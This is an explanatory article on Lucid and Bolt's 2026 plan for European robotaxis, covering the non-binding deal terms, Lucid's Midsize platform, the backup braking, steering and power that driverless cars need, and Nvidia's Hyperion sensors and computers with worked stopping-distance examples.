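# The Lucid–Bolt robotaxi plan for Europe: vehicle, driving system and timetable

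## What Lucid and Bolt agreed in September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Lucid Group, an American electric carmaker, and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced a joint plan to put driverless taxis in large European cities. Bolt wants a fleet of at least 25,000 Lucid cars. At the time of the announcement, Lucid had not yet launched the family of models from which the cars are to come.

Lucid, based in Newark, California, sells the Air, a luxury sedan, and the Gravity, a large SUV. It already had one robotaxi customer, the ride-hailing company Uber, for a programme in the United States. Bolt began in Estonia in 2013, according to PAVE Europe, a group that works on public understanding of automated vehicles. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe* that Bolt has more than 200 million customers and 4.5 million drivers and couriers in over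 850 cities. Bolt knows where people want to go and what they will pay, but it does not make cars.

### Robotaxis and the levels of automation

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Europe had very few of them in September 2026. *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026) reports that in August, Zagreb became the first European city to offer fully driverless rides to the general public. The service comes from the Chinese company Pony.ai and the Croatian developer Verne. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was still testing in Munich.

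Engineers and regulators sort automated driving by a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine can drive anywhere a person could. The levels that matter most here are 2 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car at once when it goes wrong. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human to take over there. (Level 3 sits awkwardly in between: the car drives itself for stretches but may call the human back.)

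When a delivery van has stopped in the lane on a narrow street and a cyclist is coming the other way, a Level 2 car may slow down, or it may start to pull out around the van and misjudge the cyclist. The driver has to watch for this and brake if it happens. A Level 4 car can't rely on a driver, so its system has to determine that the van is parked rather than waiting, let the cyclist through, and pass when there is room. If it finds no way past, or a sensor fails halfway, it has to bring the car to a safe stop unaided. Many robotaxi services have control-room staff who can advise a stuck car, but they can't brake for it in the half second before a collision.

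The "set conditions" are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a Level 4 system is designed and allowed to drive, known together as its operating domain. One system's domain might be the mapped streets of a single district, below 50 km/h, outside heavy rain. Level 4 does not measure how useful a vehicle is, since a shuttle that circles a business park and a taxi that covers a whole capital in winter can both qualify. SAE does not test or certify driving systems. The manufacturer states the level itself, so "designed for Level 4" describes the manufacturer's design goal.

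The agreement Lucid and Bolt announced in September 2026 is mainly about the car itself, including its body, motors and brakes. The automated driving system (ADS) is a separate product, often made by a different company. It consists of sensors, computers, and the programs that turn sensor data into steering and braking.

### The announcement, clause by clause

The subheading of Lucid Group's press release, *Lucid and Bolt Partner to Develop and Deploy Autonomous Mobility at Scale* (2026), says Bolt "aims to deploy at least 25,000" Lucid vehicles across major European cities. This is an aim, so Bolt would not break a commitment by deploying fewer. Some press coverage used firmer wording. Lambert kept "aiming", but the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), says Bolt plans to deploy the cars. Browning writes that Bolt "has agreed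 to deploy" them, a stronger claim than the companies' subheading supports. Reuters and Browning give no deadline for the 25,000 vehicles. The only date near that figure is 2035, when Bolt wants to have 100,000 automated vehicles of all makes on its platform.

Lucid and Bolt will jointly develop what they call an ADS-ready vehicle, and Lambert adds that they plan to do so from the product stage, while the car is still being designed. An ADS-ready vehicle has the backup steering, braking and power, and the sensor mounts, that an automated driving system (ADS) needs, but it cannot drive itself until that system is installed. In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the safety design because if the power assistance for the brakes fails, the driver can still slow the car by pushing hard on the pedal. Without a driver, the car loses that fallback, so engineers have to include a second means of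 braking and steering, with a power supply that survives the failure of the first. Adding all this to a finished car is slow and expensive, so the work starts during design.

The car is based on Lucid's Midsize platform, which the company's smaller and cheaper models share. Reuters and Browning call the platform "upcoming", and Lambert notes that, six weeks before the announcement, Lucid had delayed it.

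The companies turned to Hyperion, a design from the American chipmaker Nvidia, for the cars' sensors and computers. The press release's subheading describes the cars as "powered by NVIDIA Hyperion", but Reuters, Lambert and Browning, drawing on the announcement's detailed terms, write that the vehicles are *expected* to use it. NVIDIA (2026) had already listed Bolt in March among the companies developing robotaxis on Hyperion. Even a firm choice of Hyperion would have left open the larger question of which driving software the cars will use, because a carmaker can pair it with Nvidia's software or its own, as Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*.

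According to Reuters, Lucid and Bolt said they would also work with "autonomous-driving technology partners", along with European regulators and policymakers. So in September, neither company had named the supplier of the driving software. Bolt had at least one other candidate in Pony.ai. In June it had announced a test programme in Luxembourg with Pony.ai and the carmaker Stellantis, using a midsize van with Pony.ai's driverless technology. Browning also mentions a December 2025 agreement under which Bolt and Stellantis would work towards Level 4 vehicles for Europe. The Lucid plan is one of several ways Bolt is trying to get driverless cars, and the largest by number of vehicles.

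### Who does what

Lucid engineers and builds the car. Its work runs through Lucid Technologies, a new unit that combines the company's AI, driver-assistance and automated-driving teams. Bolt's counterpart is Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, which is to follow the programme from vehicle development to commercial service. The table shows the division of work as it stood in September.

| Part of the plan | Responsible | How firm in September |
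|---|---|---|
| Base car on the Midsize platform | Lucid | Stated, but the platform had yet to launch |
| ADS-ready version of the car | Lucid and Bolt together | Stated |
| Requirements for vehicle, software, safety and rider experience | Bolt | Stated |
| Computers and sensors | Nvidia | "Expected" |
| Driving software | Nobody named | Partners to follow |
| Fleet infrastructure, operating systems, agreements with cities | Bolt | Stated |
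| Owning and operating the cars | Bolt | "Intends to" |

The reports differ on how much authority Bolt has over the requirements. Browning and Lambert write that Bolt will *define* them, while Reuters writes that Bolt's unit will *help set* them. The difference would matter if, for example, Bolt wanted a sliding door or a particular backup brake and Lucid thought it too costly for a platform it also has to sell to private buyers. It is unclear from the reports who would make the final decision.

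Bolt has said that it intends to own and operate the fleet itself, which is the biggest change for the company. In ordinary ride-hailing, drivers supply the cars and the platform takes a share of each fare. A company that owns its robotaxis has to buy, insure and clean them, and it pays for the cars before they earn anything. At an assumed €50,000 per car, a round number used only for illustration, 25,000 cars would cost €1.25 billion, excluding charging depots. Neither Reuters nor Browning reports how Bolt would pay for them.

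### What the agreement binds

Holloway (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the agreement included no firm order yet (*Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*). The Reuters and Browning reports contain no price, deposit, delivery schedule or investment by either company in the other.

Companies at this stage commonly sign a memorandum of understanding to record what they mean to do together before they have settled a contract, and the September terms fit that description. Lawyers usually draft the main commercial terms (the quantities, roles and timetable) so that neither side can sue over them. They often make a few other clauses binding, covering confidentiality, who pays for what during the talks, which country's law applies, and sometimes a period in which neither party may negotiate with a rival. Whatever the document is called, a court would ask whether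 the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms are definite enough to enforce. A purchase with no price, specification or delivery dates would probably fail the second test even if the companies had written "shall" instead of "aims". Some legal systems add a duty to negotiate in good faith, but a partner who breaks it more often owes the other side its wasted costs than the profit on 25,000 cars.

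Under the published terms, Bolt could buy a few hundred cars, or none, without owing Lucid for the rest, and Lucid could deliver late. Lucid's shares still rose 5.5% on the news before the market opened that day. Any binding order would probably become public quickly, because US-listed companies generally have four business days to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about a material contract outside their ordinary business. This requirement doesn't apply to a non-binding memorandum.

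Lucid's earlier deal with Uber also began as an aim, but with more detail and backing than Bolt's. In the July 2025 announcement, as reproduced by the law firm O'Melveny, Uber aimed to deploy 20,000 or more Lucid vehicles over six years, with a first launch the following year in a major US city. The American company Nuro would supply the driving system, and a prototype was already driving itself on a closed track in Las Vegas. Uber also planned to invest in both Lucid and Nuro, including $300 million alongside the Lucid deal, by Lambert's account. The programme has since grown to at least 35,000 vehicles, and Reuters now describes Uber as committed to them, so an aim can become a firmer commitment.

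In September Lucid and Bolt named neither a city nor a software supplier. Five weeks later Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack as the driving software and Madrid as the starting point, as Lambert (2026) reported on 21 October in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. The work due to start in Madrid in 2027 is data collection, which comes well before a car can pick up a paying passenger. Two days after Lambert's report, Potter surveyed Nvidia's European projects and found that none was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads and that most still needed regulatory approval.

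## The car: Lucid's Midsize platform

Bolt's cars are due to share a platform with the Cosmos, an electric SUV that Lucid plans to start building in the second half of 2027. Neither company has named the model Bolt will use, and Bolt hasn't said which Lucid model will collect the data in Madrid in 2027. If that work begins before the summer, the car will have to be a prototype or a different model, such as the larger Gravity.

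A platform is the battery, motors, suspension, wiring and main structure that several models share beneath different bodies. Lucid outlined the Midsize platform to investors in March 2026 and detailed its engineering on 8 December, with the bodies still under sheets. Lambert (2026) reported a sighting of a camouflaged Cosmos on a Californian highway in *Lucid's $50,000 Cosmos spotted testing in California after 2027 delay*, so drivable prototypes exist.

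### What Lucid has disclosed about the platform

In its March announcement, Lucid (2026) named two SUVs, the Cosmos and the Earth, and promised a third consumer model, with prices starting below $50,000. The two SUVs share 95% of their parts, according to *Lucid's Next Battery Rewires Itself to Charge Faster* (Feder, 2026). Their rivals include the Tesla Model Y and BMW iX3, which are a little under 4.8 metres long. Lucid has not yet revealed the finished cars or their exact dimensions.

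The cars use a new drive unit called Atlas, which combines the motor, the gearing and the inverter, which converts the battery's direct current to alternating current. Using Lucid's figures, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La prochaine famille de VÉ de Lucid débutera sous les 50 000* that Atlas weighs about 68 kg, 23% less than the Gravity's drive unit, and that its materials cost about 37% less. Van Runkle (2026), in *Everything We Know About Lucid's Next Four EVs, Revealed*, gives 64 kg and 255 kW for the rear unit. The 255 is probably an error, because his horsepower figure (315) and power-to-weight ratio both correspond to 235 kW. Either output is far more than a city taxi needs.

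Lucid has not published the size of the battery. In March its officials said that the Cosmos would need only 69 kWh to travel 300 miles (483 km). Dnistran (2026) corrected his article, *Lucid Announces Cosmos And Earth EVs To Battle Tesla Model Y*, to clarify that Lucid had not promised a 300-mile range. The figure fits Lucid's efficiency target of up to 4.5 miles (7.2 km) per kWh. Most electric cars in the US manage between 2.5 and 4.0 miles per kWh in real driving, according to *I Saw The Lucid Cosmos In Person* (Kothari, 2026). No independent test of the Cosmos exists yet, and 4.5 is the upper limit of Lucid's target, so a heavier version with sensors on the roof would probably fall short of it.

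Lucid plans to offer two battery chemistries. Lithium iron phosphate costs less and lasts longer, while nickel manganese cobalt stores more energy for its weight. Lithium iron phosphate looks like the better match for a taxi that returns to a depot every night, though Bolt hasn't said which it will choose. Feder reports that the new pack has 80% fewer parts than the Gravity's and costs 60% less. Lucid's engineers told him that charging from 10% to 80% should take closer to 10 minutes than 20.

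Taxis spend much of their time in traffic and get dented, so the cost of repairing the body also matters to Bolt. Some carmakers now cast the front or rear underbody as a single large piece of aluminium, which is cheap to make but expensive to repair. Lucid uses smaller pieces, with bolted-on front and rear structures that absorb crash energy and that a workshop can replace separately. According to WardsAuto, Lucid estimates that this will save private owners about $1,000 a year in insurance.

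Lucid plans to begin production at its plant near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. Under its March 2026 plan, the Arizona factory will follow 6 to 12 months later. Dnistran reports that the Saudi plant will mainly supply the Middle East, Europe and other markets outside the US. Bolt's cars would therefore most likely come from the Saudi plant, although neither company has confirmed this.

### Whether Lucid has shown a robotaxi on this platform

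At its March investor day, Lucid presented Lunar, a concept for a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, based on the Midsize platform. Lucid gave an efficiency of about 5.5 miles per kWh and a 40% lower operating cost, but no timeline or price, according to Claims Journal's *Lucid Unveils Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxi Concept, Taking Aim at Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Lucid's announcement described Lunar as "still in the concept phase". According to the news aggregator Particle News, executives later said that no dedicated development was under way, because the consumer models came first.

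By December, Lucid's picture of its Midsize family included a robotaxi. Chilton (2026), in *Lucid's $50,000 Tesla Fighters Are Taking Shape, Debut First Half Of 2027*, identifies four covered vehicles in the photograph: the Cosmos, the Earth, an unnamed third model and a robotaxi. Van Runkle saw the same four under sheets in Lucid's design studio. The covered shapes don't prove that there are working cars underneath, and neither journalist connects the robotaxi with Bolt.

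Bolt could therefore get a modified Cosmos or a purpose-built two-seat taxi. The Cosmos would arrive sooner and could carry a family with luggage. The two-seater would use less energy and suit the many trips people take alone, but Bolt would need a second vehicle for larger groups. A car without a steering wheel is also harder to test, since a safety driver can't take over the steering.

### From electric car to ADS-ready vehicle

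Because an ADS-ready car has no driver to fall back on, engineers design it so that no single fault leaves it unable to stop under control. A system is *fail-operational* if it keeps working after a fault, perhaps at reduced strength, long enough for the car to stop safely. The backup must also be independent, because two brake units that share a fuse will both fail when it blows.

The conversion begins with actuators, the motors and valves that turn an electrical command into movement. Modern electric cars already have many of them for lane-keeping and automatic emergency braking, but a Level 4 system needs full control of them at every speed and for the whole trip. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) explains that in the Gravity, the driving system requests a rate of deceleration, and Lucid's software divides the work between the hydraulic brakes and the motors, which recharge the battery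 as they slow the car. If commands stop arriving because a computer has crashed or a cable has broken, the actuator's controller has to detect this within a fraction of a second. It then takes commands from a second computer over a separate path or carries out a stop that the driving system planned in advance. NVIDIA's *Driving on Air* describes how Lucid's earlier cars protect the data path with a ring of network cable, so that messages can still travel the other way round after a single cut.

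A robotaxi needs two units that can each build hydraulic brake pressure without a foot on the pedal. These are usually the main electronic brake booster and the stability control system's existing pump. If the booster fails, the pump takes over, often with less force. A car braking from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres. At half that deceleration it needs about 24, so a driving system that has lost its main brake booster should slow down at once and leave longer gaps. The electric motors can also slow the car, but they can't be the only backup because a full battery or a high-voltage fault can prevent them from braking.

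The steering needs either two motors or one motor with two separate sets of windings and electronics. If one half fails, the other can usually still steer a moving car, though it may be too weak to turn the wheels at a standstill. The steering also needs two sets of angle sensors. Two are barely enough, because a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. The computer then compares both readings with the way the car is actually turning.

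The car's brakes, steering and computers run on a low-voltage supply, and a short circuit there can lower the voltage for everything connected to it. An ADS-ready car has two such supplies, each with its own reserve and each powering one brake unit and half of the steering. A fast switch separates them when a fault appears. If one fails, the other has to last until the car has stopped, with its hazard lights on and its doors unlocked. NVIDIA mentions such a "dual-rail" supply in earlier Lucids. Edmunds describes a similar arrangement in Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which has separate power sources, duplicate brake and steering actuators, and duplicate computing.

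Propulsion needs less backup, since a car that loses drive can coast to the kerb if it is moving fast enough, though it may still block a lane. Chilton reports that Lucid will sell rear-wheel-drive and all-wheel-drive versions. The single-motor car should be cheaper and more efficient, but if its drive unit fails, it can't move again once it stops. A car with a motor at each end may still be able to drive slowly out of a junction if one fails.

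Sensor mounts have to be both well placed and stiff. If a camera rotates sideways by one degree, the software places an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side, enough to move a cyclist out of the car's path on the computer's map. Mounts therefore need fixed reference points, and the software has to check the alignment as the car drives. Washer jets, wipers or blown air have to clear rain, salt and insects off the sensors. If a lens stays dirty or the sensor behind it fails, neighbouring sensors with overlapping views cover part of the gap. The driving system then slows the car or pulls over, depending on how much the working sensors can still detect.

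The computers need the most cooling when the car is barely moving, as in a Madrid traffic jam in August, because little air flows past to carry the heat away. Assuming a round figure of 1 kW, the driving system gives off as much heat as a small fan heater. Carmakers usually pipe coolant past the chips. If the pump fails, the computer can drop tasks such as running the cabin displays so that it heats up more slowly, and a second computer, preferably on another cooling circuit, stops the car before the first one overheats.

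Without a driver, the taxi needs another way to detect an undone belt, a door left ajar or a passenger asleep at the destination. Cameras and switches can do this, and a voice link lets staff talk to the passenger. If the link fails, the passenger still needs a way to ask the car to stop and a way to get out. The American robotaxi developer Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) includes emergency stop buttons among the safeguards the company evaluates. The Cosmos prototype has manual door handles, which work even when the low-voltage battery is flat. But unless Bolt's version gets powered doors, a passenger who leaves a door open can strand the taxi until someone shuts it.

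### The Gravity built for Uber and Nuro

Lucid has done this once before, with the three-row Gravity for Uber's American programme. InsideEVs asked why a ride-hailing company with thin margins would pick an SUV that costs more than $80,000. Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, had told an investor conference that Lucid had "a fit-for-purpose car with a redundant architecture", meaning that much of the expensive engineering was already in the car that private customers buy.

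According to Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness*, the Gravity has duplicate sensors for steering angle, steering torque, brake pressure and brake position, and a braking path that keeps working after a fault. Lucid gives no figures for how hard the car can brake or steer after a fault.

Lucid plans to install the robotaxi version's sensors and computers on its Arizona assembly line, and Nuro adds the driving software once Uber takes the car into its fleet. Installing the equipment during assembly avoids taking apart a finished interior to run cables. The most visible change is a low unit on the roof that holds cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The roof sensors can see over parked cars, and other sensors in the body cover the areas near the doors and bumpers. Uber designed the passengers' displays and controls.

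Nuro began testing on public roads in December 2025, and in January Lucid (2026) unveiled what it called the production-intent vehicle, a design close to the one the factory will build. A fuller version of the announcement (Lucid, 2026) describes further tests on closed courses and in simulation, and makes the start of production depend on "final validation". More than 100 Gravitys have since driven in the San Francisco area and Houston with a supervisor in the driver's seat. On 24 November 2026 the companies announced the first tests without one (Kothari, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*).

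Those driverless tests of the Gravity robotaxi cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). California granted Nuro the permit in May, six months before the announcement. Uber's employees are due to ride next, and paid trips are planned for the first quarter of 2027. In January the companies had expected to launch in 2026.

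### What carries over to a Midsize car

Lucid can reuse the Gravity's division of work with the driving-system supplier. In the Gravity, the supplier's system requests a deceleration without dealing with brake pressures, and the same kind of request would suit Nvidia's software in a Midsize car. Lucid can also repeat its sequence of tests, in which it connects real components to a simulated car, drives on closed courses, runs durability tests in extreme temperatures, and then tests the car and driving system together. Uber's enlarged order, described by O'Melveny (2026), gives Lucid another reason to do this work because it includes Midsize cars as well as Gravitys. Two customers could share the cost of one ADS-ready design if their requirements are close enough.

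The Gravity's test results are much harder to reuse. A Midsize car has a different weight, wheelbase, drive unit and brake tuning, so Lucid has to measure again how it stops and turns, including after each fault. Its sensors will also sit at different heights and angles. Bolt has chosen Nvidia's software rather than Nuro's, which has done the driving in California, so even a million safe kilometres in a Gravity would be weak evidence of how well Nvidia's system brakes a Cosmos on wet cobbles.

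The wiring has changed the most. Electronic control units are the small computers that run a car's functions. Kothari counts about twelve in the Gravity and only three in the Midsize car: a large central one and one on each side. Total wiring is down to about a kilometre. Using fewer units and connectors saves money and leaves fewer parts to fail. But each unit now does more, so one failure could disable several functions at once, and the backup for the central unit becomes critical. Lucid has not explained how that backup works in the Midsize car. Until it does, the Gravity's record is only indirect evidence that the platform is ready for driverless use.

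### Lucid's plan for private Level 4 cars

Lucid also intends this hardware for private buyers. In October 2025 it announced plans to sell them Level 4 cars, with Nvidia's computers and driving software in its Midsize models. According to Tarantas News' *From Uber robotaxis to Earth*, Lucid's later roadmap starts with hands-off driving under the driver's supervision in 2027, adds Level 3 by 2028 and reaches Level 4 by 2029. WardsAuto reports that Lucid would charge up to $199 a month for Level 4.

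Bolt's costs depend partly on whether every Cosmos has backup brakes and steering. If they all do, private buyers help cover the cost of developing these parts, and Bolt's version differs mainly in its sensors, computers and cabin. If only the taxis have them, Bolt is buying a special model in much smaller numbers. Feder reports that the platform will have Level 4 capability built into its hardware from the start, and the prototype Kothari saw in March had a lidar in its grille. Both suggest that every Cosmos will have the backups, but Lucid also has to keep the starting price under $50,000, and it hasn't said whether the cheapest version includes them all.

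A private Level 4 car is in some ways a harder product than a robotaxi. Its owner will want to take it to places nobody has tested, may never clean the sensors, and may put off repairs. Bolt can keep its taxis within a few districts and inspect them every night, so it could in principle use the hardware before Lucid offers Level 4 to private owners.

### What price and efficiency are worth to a fleet owner

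Bolt intends to own the cars, so it would pay for the purchase and the electricity. The table shows these two costs for three hypothetical cars. Each drives 80,000 km a year for five years and has no resale value afterwards, and electricity costs $0.30 per kWh. The prices are American list prices before tax, without the driving system. The figures exclude financing, insurance, repairs, cleaning and staff.

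| Hypothetical car | Price | Efficiency | Purchase per km | Electricity per km | Sum per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midsize at Lucid's targets | $50,000 | 4.5 miles/kWh | 12.5 cents | 4.1 cents | 16.6 cents |
| Same price, less efficient | $50,000 | 3.0 miles/kWh | 12.5 cents | 6.2 cents | 18.7 cents |
| Same efficiency, price of a Gravity | $80,000 | 4.5 miles/kWh | 20.0 cents | 4.1 cents | 24.1 cents |

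The lower price saves 7.5 cents per kilometre and the better efficiency saves about 2 cents, or roughly $1,650 per car each year and $41 million across 25,000 cars. Better efficiency also lowers the purchase price because the car needs a smaller battery, and Lucid says the battery makes up 30–40% of an electric car's cost. A car that gets 3.0 miles per kWh needs a 100 kWh battery for a 300-mile range, while the more efficient car needs 69 kWh. If cells and packaging cost $100 per kWh, the smaller battery saves about $3,100.

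The car would fall short of the headline figure in city driving. At an average speed of 20 km/h, a 1 kW computer load uses an extra 5 kWh per 100 km, which adds 1.5 cents per kilometre to each row. A Midsize car with a 69 kWh battery would then travel about 370 km on a charge, well above the roughly 220 km a day assumed here. It could charge overnight at a depot and rarely need an expensive fast charger.

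Taxis also drive empty between passengers. If 40% of the distance earns nothing, the 16.6 cents in the first row become 27.7 cents per paid kilometre. The largest cost missing from the table is the driving system. If its sensors, computers and backup parts cost $30,000 per car, they would add 7.5 cents per kilometre, as much as the price difference between the Midsize car and the Gravity. Lucid and Bolt have not published the system's cost.

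## The hardware that senses and computes: Nvidia Hyperion

The sensors and computers in Bolt's cars are due to follow Hyperion, an Nvidia reference design that specifies which parts to use and how to connect them. Carmakers then build the parts into their own vehicles. According to the technology analyst firm Counterpoint Research, carmakers can "adopt or adapt" the sensor set, which comes with a matching computer board and guidance on where to place each sensor.

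A car with Hyperion but no driving software can record a street but can't respond to it. The cameras measure brightness and the lidar measures distance. Software has to work out which measurements belong to a cyclist, predict where she is going and choose a path around her. Bolt has picked Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack to do this. Nvidia defines Hyperion inconsistently. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* calls it a "sensor and compute platform" to combine with the Alpamayo Stack, while in June NVIDIA (2026) counted its own driving software as part of Hyperion. The narrower definition fits better, since several companies run other firms' software on the same hardware.

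### What Hyperion 10 contains

Hyperion 10 is the latest numbered version. Nvidia does not appear to have announced a successor in 2026, and its current product page gives no version number. The table compares Hyperion 10 with Hyperion 8, using Nvidia's specifications.

| Part | Hyperion 8 | Hyperion 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exterior cameras | 12 | 14 |
| Radars | 9 | 9 |
| Lidars | 1 | 1 (but see below) |
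| Ultrasonic sensors | 12 | 12 |
| Interior cameras | 3 | 4 |
| Exterior microphones | None listed | One array |
| Main computers | 2 Drive AGX Orin | 2 Drive AGX Thor |
| Highest level of automation | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Nvidia's documents differ on how many lidars Hyperion 10 has. The specifications list one, but NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, a blog post about robotaxis, lists three and otherwise the same exterior sensors. Nvidia may have added two for robotaxis, or one of the documents may be wrong. Digital Engineering 24/7's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen DRIVE Hyperion Autonomous Vehicle Platform* (2022) had already reported three for the planned Hyperion 9. The single lidar on Hyperion 8 faces forward, according to Electronic Design's *Autonomous-Vehicle Hardware*. A cyclist beside the car is therefore outside the lidar's view, and the other sensors have to detect her.

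Drive AGX Thor is a system-on-a-chip, which combines several kinds of processor on one piece of silicon. Nvidia rates each Thor at up to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, or 2,000 trillion on less precise 4-bit numbers. On the 8-bit measure, two Thors have about four times the computing power of the two Orins in Hyperion 8. Real programs run below these peaks, partly because the chip has to wait for data from memory. A robotaxi must also be able to stop safely with only one chip working, so its engineers can't fill both with work the car constantly needs.

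### What each kind of sensor measures

Cameras record colour and fine detail, which makes them the only sensors here that can read a traffic light or a road sign. They don't measure distance directly, so the software has to estimate it from an object's apparent size, its position on the road, or the difference between two views. A low sun can wash out the image, darkness leaves it underexposed, and a single raindrop on the lens can blur a whole pedestrian.

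Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to measure distance. It also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding from the change in the echo's frequency. Rain, fog and darkness hardly affect it. But it can't easily separate two objects that are close together, and a person returns a much weaker echo than a parked van beside them. Radio waves also bounce off metal barriers, which can make the radar detect objects that aren't there.

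Lidar does something similar with laser light. A pulse that hits a wall 50 metres away comes back after a third of a microsecond, and thousands of pulses build a three-dimensional picture accurate to a few centimetres. Lidar works at night because it supplies its own light. It may detect objects that reflect little of its light, such as a black coat or a tyre on the road, only at short range. Heavy rain and spray scatter the pulses, and a wet road can reflect them away from the car.

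Ultrasonic sensors use sound to detect objects within a few metres, such as kerbs, bollards or a child crouching by the bumper. Wind can disturb their readings, and soft clothing absorbs some of the sound. They are little use at 50 km/h, when the car covers their whole range in a fraction of a second. The microphones can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view.

### A pedestrian steps out between parked cars

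A robotaxi is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, along a street lined with parked cars. A man steps out from between two of them, 15 metres ahead. Nvidia's specifications give no overall reaction time, so most of the timings in this example are assumptions.

While the man is behind a van, the sensors can detect almost nothing of him. Radio waves sometimes pass under a parked vehicle and bounce off someone's legs, but the echo is too faint to rely on. Once his shoulder clears the bumper, he appears in the next camera image, which reaches the computer about 0.05 seconds later. A neural network marks a region of the image as a person, and a few lidar pulses hit his coat and show that he is 15 metres away. The radar adds little at first because it measures speed only towards or away from the car. He is walking across the car's path, so his echo shows about the same closing speed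 as those from the parked cars. The software therefore compares successive images and lidar scans, which takes another 0.1 seconds and shows that he is moving into the lane.

The driving system now has to change its plan. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia designed one of its driving models to run ten times a second on Thor. If the man's position arrives just after a cycle has started, it waits up to 0.1 seconds for the next one, and calculating a new path takes perhaps another 0.1 seconds. The car has no room to swerve because a van is coming the other way, so the system requests a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The brakes need about 0.15 seconds to build up pressure. By then half a second has passed and the car has travelled 5 metres. It stops after another 6.25 metres, with 3.75 metres between the bumper and the man.

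### The same street with a camera or a computer lost

Suppose the main forward camera fails just as the man steps out. Neighbouring cameras cover part of the same view, so they still show him, though nearer the edge of the image and perhaps in less detail. The lidar and radar keep working. If the software takes another 0.1 seconds to confirm the detection, the car travels one metre further and stops 2.75 metres short of him. If the camera failed a few minutes earlier, the driving system should already have slowed the car. At 30 km/h, the car stops more than 5.5 metres short of him, even with the slower detection.

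A low sun can dazzle all the forward cameras at once, so spare cameras don't help. The car then has to detect a pedestrian with lidar and radar, which is the main reason to pay for three overlapping kinds of sensor. Heavy rain and a low sun behind a pedestrian in a black coat could weaken two of the three at once. The remedy in such conditions is to drive more slowly or stop the service, and the definition of the operating domain has to specify when.

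Losing a computer is more serious, because the data from every sensor has to pass through one. Suppose one Thor fails as the man appears. If the other has been receiving the same sensor data and running its own driving program, even a simpler one, it can take over when the regular status signal from the first stops. If the takeover adds 0.2 seconds, the car still stops 1.75 metres short of him. With only one Thor, the brakes could only carry out a stop that the driving system had planned before the man appeared. Such a stop would normally be gentle, to protect passengers and the traffic behind. If it began after 0.2 seconds and slowed the car at 3 metres per second squared, the car would hit him at about 17 km/h.

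Nvidia says Hyperion 10 can keep driving when a sensor or computing component fails. In Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis*, Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, described a more modest goal, which is for a backup to take over so that the car can reach a safe stop. A serious fault would therefore probably end a passenger's trip, even if the backup worked.

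The two Thors sit on a single board, according to NVIDIA. The second chip protects against a failure of the first, but a coolant leak or a collision could disable both. Two identical chips running identical software can also fail on the same input. Lucid could add a small third computer elsewhere in the car, with its own power supply and just enough sensors to brake and pull over, but neither Lucid nor Bolt has announced one.

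Nvidia also calls Hyperion 10 "ASIL-D capable". ASIL D is the strictest level in ISO 26262, the international standard for dangerous faults in a car's electronics. "Capable" means that a carmaker can use the hardware in a system that meets the level, but Lucid would still have to show that the complete car does. The standard covers malfunctions, not errors made when every part is working properly, such as the software mistaking a man for a picture on the side of a van. Engineers need other kinds of evidence to rule out those errors.

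### Why so many companies use one design

When NVIDIA (2026) announced new partners in March, it argued that a standard design shortens validation and lets fleets learn faster. Once Nvidia has shown that a certain camera works with the Thor board in extreme heat and cold, the next carmaker can concentrate on its own mounts, wiring and cooling. Similar sensors also produce similar data, so recordings from one car model are more useful for another. Outside assessors can also do some of their work just once. NVIDIA (2025) reported that two German inspection companies, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, had assessed the platform's safety and cybersecurity. They did not assess a finished Lucid, so Bolt can reuse only part of the result.

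Shared parts should also cost less. If, for illustration, a sensor set cost €100 million to develop and test, that would be €4,000 per car across Bolt's 25,000 cars and €200 per car across 500,000. Sensor makers have a reason to join because one approval gives them access to several carmakers. Poorsartep's *NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem* lists Bosch, Hesai, Sony and ZF among the suppliers that have done so. A carmaker that can choose between approved suppliers can bargain harder over the price.

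The design also lets a carmaker choose its hardware before its driving software, or change the software later. The table shows some of the programmes that NVIDIA, 凤凰网 and Potter link to Hyperion, with Bolt's for comparison.

| Companies | Vehicle or service | Driving software |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt and Lucid | Robotaxis in Europe | Nvidia |
| Mercedes-Benz and Uber | Robotaxi based on the S-Class | Nvidia |
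| Volvo Cars | Future passenger cars | Nvidia |
| Nissan and Uber | Prototype robotaxi | Wayve |
| Stellantis and Uber | Driverless ride service | Wayve |
| VinFast | Level 4 cars for Southeast Asia | Autobrains |
| WeRide and Grab | Robotaxis in Southeast Asia | WeRide |
| Isuzu and TIER IV | Buses | TIER IV |
| Einride | Freight trucks | Einride |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | ID. Buzz AD van | Open to different systems |

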